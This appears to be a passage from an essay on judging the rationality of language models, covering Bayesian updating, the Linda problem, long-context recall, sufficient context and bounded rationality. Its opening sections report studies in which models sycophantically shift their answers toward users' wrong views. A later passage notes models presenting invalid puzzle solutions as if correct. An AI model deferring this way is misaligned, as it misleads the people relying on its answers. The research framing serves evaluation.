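| How often the user is right | Confidence after she disagrees |
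|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

The model should change its answer only if the user's reliability exceeds the model's initial confidence. The table assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. If a second, equally independent user with 80% reliability also disagrees, the model's confidence should fall from 69% to 36%. If the first user repeats her objection, it should stay at 69%, because she has added no evidence. A user who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer should not change the model's confidence.

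In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked each model for its initial probability that a claim was true, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and its final probability for the claim. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what the final probability should have been, given the model's other answers. The claims concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. In some prompts a named third party believed the claim, and in others the user did.

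Every model moved towards the user's view. Starting from 50%, the measured shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 54% and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to about 76%. Each model moved more towards the user's view than towards a third party's, although most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also appeared when a third party held the opinion.

The effect on coherence was less clear. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' final probabilities missed the Bayesian figure by between 20 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 45 (Mistral 7B), measured as a root-mean-square error. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by at most six points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others, so most of the incoherence did not come from pleasing the user. Error did rise when a model had already overshot the Bayesian figure and then moved further towards the user, but such a move necessarily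 increases the error.

Atwell and colleagues calculate the correct figure without the user's opinion, as if it carried no information. That is too strict if the user knows something about the subject. Their comparison with a third party partly corrects for this, since a stranger's opinion should count about as much as an unknown user's. The comparison also revealed a side effect of training the small Llama model on its most Bayesian answers. The extra influence of the user's view almost disappeared, but the model began to follow third parties, which it had previously ignored.

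In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models had answered correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when its source had a better stated record of accuracy, and an apparently credible source swayed them far more than the user did. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that they were not deferring merely to please the person reading.

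These shifts go in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but they may be the wrong size. On a ten-option question, if errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, a model should still switch only when the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Testing this requires knowing that confidence, which Shapira and colleagues point out is usually unknown in ordinary conversation. They use Bayes' rule as an ideal for judging whether an update is warranted, and so in effect apply the evidence-relative standard.

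A model can also appear less sycophantic because it is stubborn. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the added claim was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much better if we measure only deference to users, but it also rejected most of the answers from credible sources. System prompts that warned against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt answers from either users or credible sources.

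Shapira and colleagues found a partial explanation inside two smaller models. They zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact. Developers who want a model to ignore bad objections and accept good ones therefore have to measure both behaviours.

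### Linda and the choice of norm

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows which rule a question calls for. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which rule applies in the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous in a 1983 paper. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, about 85% of respondents chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so that option cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and argued that people judge how closely Linda resembles each description instead of how probable it is.

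The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had already argued in 1981 that experiments of this kind cannot show people to be irrational, because norms of reasoning rest on ordinary people's considered intuitions. In his view, a wrong answer may be a slip, or the experimenter may have applied the wrong norm, but neither would show that people's underlying competence is faulty. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", and that a reader who assumes Linda's description is there for a reason may sensibly choose one of these meanings. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the error.

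Tversky and Kahneman addressed the point about meaning by asking respondents which option they would rather bet on, and more than half still chose the feminist bank teller. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, whatever "probable" means. The objection therefore weakens a verdict based on the original wording much more than one based on bets. Before concluding that a chatbot commits the fallacy, an assessor should likewise ask it for bets or frequencies, since it may have learned the everyday meaning of "probable" from its training text.

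Zhou and colleagues included conjunction problems in their benchmark. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 and the larger Qwen models were much less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases they tested. The researchers also changed names and numbers in three famous tests, including one on the conjunction fallacy, in case the models had memorised them. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 0.882, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.647 to 0.588. A model could still recognise the Linda problem under another name, so this does not rule out memorisation. Solving the problem also does not show that a model's judgements are coherent in general. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, GPT-4's probability judgements were incoherent in much the same ways as people's.

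The norm is also disputed in cases other than the Linda problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. This violates the standard theory of expected utility under uncertainty, but Andrews notes that some people might want such caution in an AI system. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the example of agents that take random actions while learning, which makes their choices look inconsistent but helps them find out what works.

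### Coherent and absurd

A system can satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong. If Gemini had given the year 2024 a probability of 99%, all other years together 1%, and every news article from 2025 a matching chance of being forged, nobody could have made a Dutch book against it. Andrews accepts that a coherent system's probabilities or utilities could be well-defined but terrible, and he recommends testing coherence in addition to other tests.

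Coherence is a useful additional check because removing incoherence can improve a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecasting system gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry. The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, and looking at the sky might improve the forecast far more. Incoherence can also be a sign of other faults. Andrews reports that in the study by Paleka and colleagues, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

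### Whose beliefs are they?

A person who contradicts herself has one set of beliefs to reconcile. A language model does not carry information from one call to the next, so it is unclear whether its answers in separate calls express one set of beliefs.

A model that chose at random within each pair of options would be transitive in 75% of triples, because only two of the eight possible patterns of choice form a cycle. A score of 75% is therefore no better than chance. Chance alone can also make a model look irrational when its tendencies fit a single ranking. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the higher option in each pair only 90% of the time. About 9% of such triples will still form a cycle.

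*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines the axioms over the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens for each option, so a model that picks A 60% of the time does not contradict itself by picking another option the other 40%. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role. He still counts it as a violation if rewording a question changes the model's answer.

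Contradictions between separate calls count against the system, but not necessarily against the model's reasoning. If a bettor sells the forecasting system a rain ticket in one conversation and a dry ticket in another, the system's owner still loses $10 and can fairly call the system incoherent. To show that the model reasoned badly, an assessor needs a case where both answers were in the same context window and the model could have compared them.

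## What information counts as available to a system

A coherent system can still give absurd answers, so an assessor also needs the evidence-relative standard. That standard does not define which information counts as available. A language model may have been trained on a fact two years ago, have it on page 140 of a document in its context window, or be able to retrieve it with one database query.

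Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, and it says yes. She takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely. The answer is wrong in any case, but how harshly we should judge the chatbot depends on where the information about her warfarin was.

### Five places a fact can be

1. In the prompt. The customer's message says that she takes warfarin. This is the clearest case for holding the chatbot to a fact, because she could hardly have made it easier to use. The main excuse would be that a small model may never have learned what warfarin does.
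2. Deep in a long context. She has uploaded 200 pages of medical records, and one line on page 140 mentions warfarin. The service accepted the file, so she can fairly assume that it used all of it. But models use some parts of a long input much less reliably than others, and nothing in her question points to that page.
3. In the weights. She mentions warfarin, and the model has to supply the fact that ibuprofen is risky with it. That warning is common enough to expect of any large model. The demand is harder to justify for rare facts, since nobody has a list of what the weights hold.
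4. Behind a tool. The pharmacy's database lists her prescriptions, and the chatbot can query it. A query takes a second, and the pharmacy presumably connected the database for this purpose. On the other hand, databases can be out of date, and a system that looked up everything that might matter would never finish.
5. With the user. She got the warfarin from a hospital abroad and no record mentions it, but she would say so if the chatbot asked. One question is cheap. A questionnaire before every answer is not, and a program running overnight may have nobody to ask.

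### Having a reason and being expected to have it

Errol Lord argues in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018) that to possess a reason, a person must be in a position both to know a fact and to use it as the reason it is. A visitor who sees that a patient's eyes are yellow but doesn't know that this can indicate liver disease meets only the first condition. A person can meet that condition without having noticed the fact. Timothy Williamson, whose work made the phrase "in a position to know" common, uses it for facts that are in plain view, even if no one has seen them yet.

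Sanford Goldberg argues in *Should Have Known* (2017) that a person should have known a fact if she didn't know it and other people were entitled to expect something of her that required knowing it. Social roles create many of these entitlements. A doctor who stopped reading journals ten years ago should have known about a danger that last year's issues described, even though none of the evidence she had pointed to it.

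The two accounts agree about the prompt and come apart further down the list.

| Where the fact was | Did the chatbot possess it as a reason? (Lord) | Should it have known? (Goldberg) |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Yes, if it can tell that warfarin matters here | Yes |
| On page 140 | Only if it can find and use a line in that position | Yes, if the pharmacy invites customers to upload whole records |
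| In the weights | Yes, if an ordinary question brings the fact out | Yes for a common interaction, probably not for one that a single case report describes |
| In the database | No, but it had a reason to look | Yes, because checking prescriptions is part of a pharmacy's job |
| With the customer | No, but it may have had a reason to ask | Yes, if pharmacists routinely ask about other medicines |

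On Lord's account, the criticism in the last two rows applies to an earlier step rather than to the answer. The chatbot had only a question about a headache, and "yes" may fit that information. Its mistake was to answer before querying the database, like Russell and Norvig's pedestrian who crosses the road without looking.

Lord's account has the awkward consequence that the worse a model is at using long documents, the fewer reasons it possesses and the less we can criticise its answers. Goldberg's account avoids this by basing what a system should take into account on what others may expect of it. But evidentialists such as Richard Feldman reply that failing to gather evidence is a different fault from believing badly on the evidence one has, and that only the second makes a belief irrational. Unlike the pharmacy, a chatbot has no profession, and its advertising may promise too much, so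 it is also unclear what anyone may expect of it. It therefore seems best to use Lord's account for the model's answer and Goldberg's for the service as a whole, including the people who decided what to connect to the model.

### Lines that models miss in long inputs

We can measure whether a model can use what is on page 140 of a long document. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed the same kind of reasoning task at different points in inputs of 64,000 tokens, very roughly 50,000 English words. The model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the tasks when they came at the end and 8% when they came in the middle, a difference that an average over positions would have hidden.

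Researchers call such a drop the lost-in-the-middle effect, and not every model shows it. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the context, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such effect in a Claude model, even with 97.5% of its context window full. Each of the study's queries had exactly one right answer and named a drug, a target and a laboratory test, which gave the model exact words to look for.

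The customer's question gives the chatbot no such help, because it never mentions warfarin. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this situation. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a sentence somewhere in a long text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model must find the sentence and also recall from its weights that the opera house is in Dresden, so a wrong answer may come from failing at either step. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. Changing how the model handles token positions raised the score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. With slightly different processing, then, the model could use many of the facts it had missed.

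A model that can find the relevant information in its input may still fail to use it well. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the evidence was immediately before the question. Models did better when they recited the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a task with a long input into one with a short input.

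Larger and newer models do better, but not on everything. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the simpler versions of the tasks, but the performance of all the models dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. The advertised size of a context window is therefore a poor guide to which facts in it a model possesses as reasons. An assessor has to know how the model performs on inputs of the same length, with the fact in the same position and a question that hints at the fact no more than the original question did.

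Long inputs also make it less reasonable to fault a system for not searching further. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four openly available models on web research, with context windows of 200,000 tokens or more. The models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their windows were full, and did so more often as failed searches accumulated in the context. Telling them to continue had little effect. A fact may therefore be unavailable to an agent that has already made fifty queries, even if a fresh agent would find it with its first.

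### The reversal curse

A model may be able to recall a fact stored in its weights when asked in one direction but not in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Given the description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but almost never if they had put the name first. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

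Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this part of their evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data, and its developer may have trained it not to reveal personal information. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the context window, so how fully a fact is available can depend on whether it is in the prompt or only in the weights.

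The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using different questions from the 2023 study. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 could answer direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions on 74%. Using a chain of thought reduced the difference from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

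*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. It found that a method worked only if training made the model predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. It also found signs that the model stored the two directions as separate entries in its weights, rather than as one fact it could read both ways. Someone who sees a model answer correctly in one direction should therefore still be careful about assuming it can answer in the other.

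### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues also wanted to know how often a wrong answer means that the model lacks the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when given the Wikipedia text that led up to it, or answer a question placed after that text. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. The model had eight attempts at each completion or question, and had to be right in more than half of those that could be graded.

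Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without a chain of thought, and 11% to 12% with one. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, close to the 99.5% from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

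Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four. A model that passed each of four independent questions 95% of the time would pass all four only 81% of the time. But the definitions cannot explain why a chain of thought recovers so much. With one, models trained to reason recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they had not encoded.

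Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that models recall related facts in their chain of thought before answering, and that inventing one of these facts makes a wrong final answer more likely.

A much smaller hint can also work. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The correct first token carries some information about the answer, and the models rarely found it without help. The customer at the pharmacy gets little benefit from a warning that the chatbot could have completed if someone else had started it.

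Developers can make it easier or harder for a model to recall facts without adding or removing any. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on example answers cut a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposite effect, in which reinforcement learning rewarded a model's rare correct answers until it gave them reliably. If further training makes a pharmacy's chatbot fail to recall a drug warning, its answer may be excusable by Lord's standard, but the developer should have tested for that failure.

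### Answers that a model never gives

The hardest case for any account of availability comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They defined a model's knowledge by how well it ranks answers. For each question, they took every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and measured the share in which the correct one scored higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

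The score can come from outside or inside the model. An external score uses only token probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. They call it hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

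The study tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe beat the best external score in every comparison. Its average margin was 40%, but the margin was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

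For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The share was still 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Lord's second condition counts against saying that the model had the answer and withheld it, because the model could not use the fact in answering. Extracting the fact took an outside classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions. Such a probe may also pick up shortcuts, such as favouring manufacturers whose names appear in the question. Hidden knowledge is not a reason to call an answer irrational, just as we would not call a witness dishonest because a brain scan detected a face she could not recall. It does give developers a reason to look for better ways of bringing facts out.

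### Sufficient context

Facts in the context window allow a cleaner test because the assessor can read what the system was given. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program selects passages and places them in the context window before the model answers. If the answer is wrong, either the search supplied too little or the model misused what it had. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for telling these two failures apart.

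They call the context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. The definition covers only the supplied text, not the model's weights. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A text can be sufficient even if the reader has to combine several facts, but not if the reader has to assume a connection that the text leaves out. For example, a text that says Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

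A second language model labels the text sufficient or insufficient. It receives the question and the text, but not the correct answer or the chatbot's reply. Before choosing a label, it is instructed to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and work through them. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched the human labels on 81%.

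Using the human labels, Joren and colleagues then split the results of several 2024 models. In the remaining cases the models declined to answer.

| Model | Correct, sufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text | Correct, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

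The text was sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. GPT-4o therefore gave 16 wrong answers, eight of each kind, and Claude gave 21, only two of them with sufficient text. GPT-4o made fewer errors overall, but if a better search always supplied sufficient text and the rates stayed the same, Claude would make about four errors in 115 cases and GPT-4o about 15. The pharmacy should fix the search whichever model it uses, but if it uses GPT-4o, it also needs a model that reads more carefully.

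A model with insufficient text can be excused for not answering, but not for giving a confident wrong answer, since it could have declined. Supplying text seems to make declining less likely. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no text and only 18.6% when it had some. Joren and colleagues tried training a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on examples that said "I don't know", but it still gave wrong answers more often than it declined. Combining a label for whether the text was sufficient with the model's own stated confidence worked better. In some settings, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

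The method has two limits. First, models can answer correctly even when the text is insufficient. On three larger benchmarks, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from its weights, as when the text named an actress and the model recalled her role. Second, sufficient text can be false. The railway's winter timetable fully supported the answer 23:40, so the method would label it sufficient and count the answer as an error with sufficient text, although the chatbot had read the timetable correctly. Before blaming the model for such an error, an assessor must check that the text supported the right answer.

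### Asking for the missing piece

When a system has given a wrong answer and it is unclear whether it could have used the fact it needed, the simplest test is to ask it for that fact in a new session. The assessor uses the same model, system prompt and tools but leaves out the old conversation, because the wrong answer in it might influence the next one. For the pharmacy, the question might be "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin?" or, with the medical records attached, "Which medicines does this patient take?"

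If the chatbot gives the fact reliably, it had the fact but failed to find it or apply it when the customer asked. This does not show that it could have used the fact the first time, because the direct question names warfarin, or at least prompts it to look for medicines, whereas the customer asked about a headache. A second test should therefore repeat her original question word for word with the fact placed beside it. If the chatbot now warns her, it can use the fact once it has it, and the difficulty was in finding it. If it still says yes, it has not connected the fact with the question.

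A single correct answer may also be a guess. A chatbot that calls every combination of drugs unsafe will pass the test on warfarin, so the assessor should also test a harmless combination. When a system answers from documents, it helps to require it to give the lines that support its answer, as *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) does to distinguish use of the text from luck.

A model's failure to state a fact is harder to interpret than success, because a fact that comes up in one run out of twenty will be absent from all of ten fresh sessions about 60% of the time. The assessor should repeat the question, reverse it, allow a chain of thought and offer a multiple-choice version. If the model succeeds only on the multiple-choice version, it can recognise the fact but perhaps not produce it, which is a weak basis for criticising an answer it had to write unaided. If it fails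 every version, it may lack the fact or just be unable to retrieve it. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to train next, but hardly affects a judgement of the answer, because the model could not have used the fact either way.

For long documents, the assessor should ask the question once with the whole file and once with only page 140. If the system succeeds only with the single page, that suggests the original failure came from the length of the file or the position of the line. Testing with tools needs more care because a search today may return pages that did not exist when the system answered. ChatGPT's correct answer about Maduro on January 5 does not by itself prove that a search two days earlier would have found the news. If the logs make it possible, the assessor should replay the search results from the time of the original answer and use the same model version.

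## What a system could be expected to work out

A system can have all the facts it needs and still miss what follows from them. Suppose a customer gives a pharmacy's chatbot a list of the 20 medicines she takes and asks whether they are safe together. The list is in the context window, and the weights hold most of the known interactions. But 20 medicines make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a chatbot that must answer within seconds may not check them all. If it misses a dangerous pair, an assessor has to decide how much of that checking it was reasonable to expect.

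### "Ought implies can" in reasoning

According to the principle that ought implies can, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. For example, a bystander who cannot swim does no wrong by staying out of the water when someone is drowning. Applied to reasoning, the principle means we should not criticise a thinker for missing a conclusion she could not have reached.

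Logic by itself makes no allowance for what a thinker can work out. If a rational thinker had to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would be irrational until she had accepted every theorem. Even avoiding contradictions is too much to ask. One way to check beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false, and each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a computer could check only about 138 independent beliefs this way, even if it ran for 20 billion years and checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton.

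Whether an output is rational depends heavily on what we mean when we say a system "can" work something out. Suppose a user gives a chatbot the product of two secret prime numbers, each 300 digits long, and asks for the primes. The product determines the primes, and the chatbot could find them by trying one divisor after another, but only if we ignore how long that would take. It would be reasonable for the chatbot to say it can't work out the answer, but not to give two wrong primes, since it could quickly check them by multiplying.

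Some philosophers deny that the principle applies to belief. Richard Feldman compares believers to teachers, who ought to explain things clearly even if they can't. David Christensen defends coherent probabilities as an ideal that no human can reach. Both views make sense if we are grading an answer. We can say that the chatbot's answer about the 20 medicines fell short of the ideal without saying that the chatbot should have done better. Whether it should have depends on its limits.

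### When to stop thinking

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, built such limits into the standard of rationality. In 1955 he objected that the rational agent of economic theory knows all its options and calculates the expected utility of each, which no real person or machine can do. Simon's agent starts with an aspiration level, a result it would accept. It looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. For example, someone selling a house sets a price and accepts the first offer that meets it. She raises the price if good offers are easy to find and lowers it if they are rare. Simon later called this satisficing, and the wider approach bounded rationality.

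Satisficing does not tell the agent how high to aim. A more exact approach subtracts the cost of computation from the expected utility of its result:

V(t) = E[U(a_t)] − C(t)

Here a_t is the output the system would give after computing for time t, and C(t) is the cost of computing for that long. The system should stop when V(t) is highest.

Suppose a courier waits in her van while a program plans her route, so that every minute of computing costs her a minute.

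| Minutes of computing | Minutes of driving on the best route so far | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 2 | 47 | 49 |
| 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 60 | 44 | 104 |

The program should stop after two minutes. Its route is three minutes longer than the shortest one, although the map and the addresses determined the shortest route from the start. If the program could have run overnight, the same route would have been a poor result.

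To use the formula, we also have to decide whose costs count. Suppose a longer check of the customer's medicines costs the pharmacy 2 cents and lowers the chance of missing a dangerous pair from 1% to 0.5%. If a miss does $10,000 of harm, the longer check prevents $50 of harm on average. Stopping early would then be rational only if we ignored the harm to the customer.

Some measures of irrationality ignore how much computation an answer takes. Qian and He's measure compares each answer with the best possible one, so the courier's program would score badly on it. But they also found that longer chains of thought bring diminishing returns. That is a reason to take computation into account, because at some point the next thousand tokens improve the answer too little to justify the computation they use.

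### Judging the program

Working out when to stop also takes time, and so does working out how long to spend on that. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in 1995 by leaving the optimisation to the designer, who does it before the agent has to act. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in its environment:

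l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that machine M can run

E is the environment, U is the performance measure, and V is the expected score of the program on that machine. The formula needs no separate penalty for time, because a slow program already loses points by acting late.

Russell and Subramanian illustrated their theory with an automated mail sorter. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a belt brings such a machine one letter a second. One program reads a postcode in a second and gets 97% right. Another gets 99.5% right but takes three seconds, so it misses two of every three letters. In an hour, the faster program sorts 3,492 of 3,600 letters correctly and the slower one sorts 1,194. If the machine can run only these two programs, and an unread letter is as bad as a misread one, the faster program is bounded-optimal.

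The fast program will still send 108 letters an hour to the wrong place. The careful program might have read any one of them correctly, but installing it would have been a mistake. Bounded optimality is therefore a standard for the program as a whole, and the best program available can still produce a poor output. An assessor who sees only one misdirected letter cannot tell whether the sorter was badly designed.

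Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to the human mind. In their resource-rational analysis, published in 2020, a researcher specifies the problem people face, the mental operations they could use and how much time and effort those operations take. The researcher then derives the best way to use the operations, compares it with what people do and revises the assumptions. One application is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just considered. If people adjust their estimates in small steps and each step takes time and effort, the best policy is to stop adjusting a little early, so the apparent bias may be a sensible use of time.

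A bounded-optimal system runs the best possible program for its computers. Nobody knows what that program is for the computers that run a language model, and training is not guaranteed to find it. But an assessor can compare a system with others that people have built from the same model. This can show that the system was not bounded-optimal, but it can rarely show that a system was bounded-optimal.

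### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute about what language models can work out began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size.

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
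- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target.

The prompts stated the rules, so the models needed no other facts. A simulator checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for both on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

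Near the point of failure, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same problem size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the difficulty was not just in finding a method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Writing less on a harder puzzle can be rational. Under the formula for stopping, a model should give up if more thinking has almost no chance of success. But a model that gives up for that reason should report that it has no solution, not present a list of moves that breaks the rules as if it were one.

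### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely discussed reply came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the tests had measured something other than reasoning. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across, yet Shojaee and colleagues scored every failure to do so as an error. This scoring plainly violates the principle that "ought implies can", since the only correct answer was that the puzzle is impossible.

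Lawsen objected that Tower of Hanoi answers are very long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Some models stopped before reaching the limit, and one wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long". Long answers also make errors more likely. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, although he ran only a few trials.

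In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Most of the models they tested already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed well before the token limit, as Lawsen concedes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence that the models weren't merely saving space, because a model that stops early would leave an unfinished list rather than make an illegal move.

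Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but not other slips, since the most probable token can be wrong. They gave little weight to the short programs because the algorithm is well known and probably appears in the training data. They excluded tools for the same reason a mathematics teacher makes students integrate by hand.

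*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports Lawsen's view that small errors accumulate. Models were asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched the pattern expected from accumulating small random errors. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

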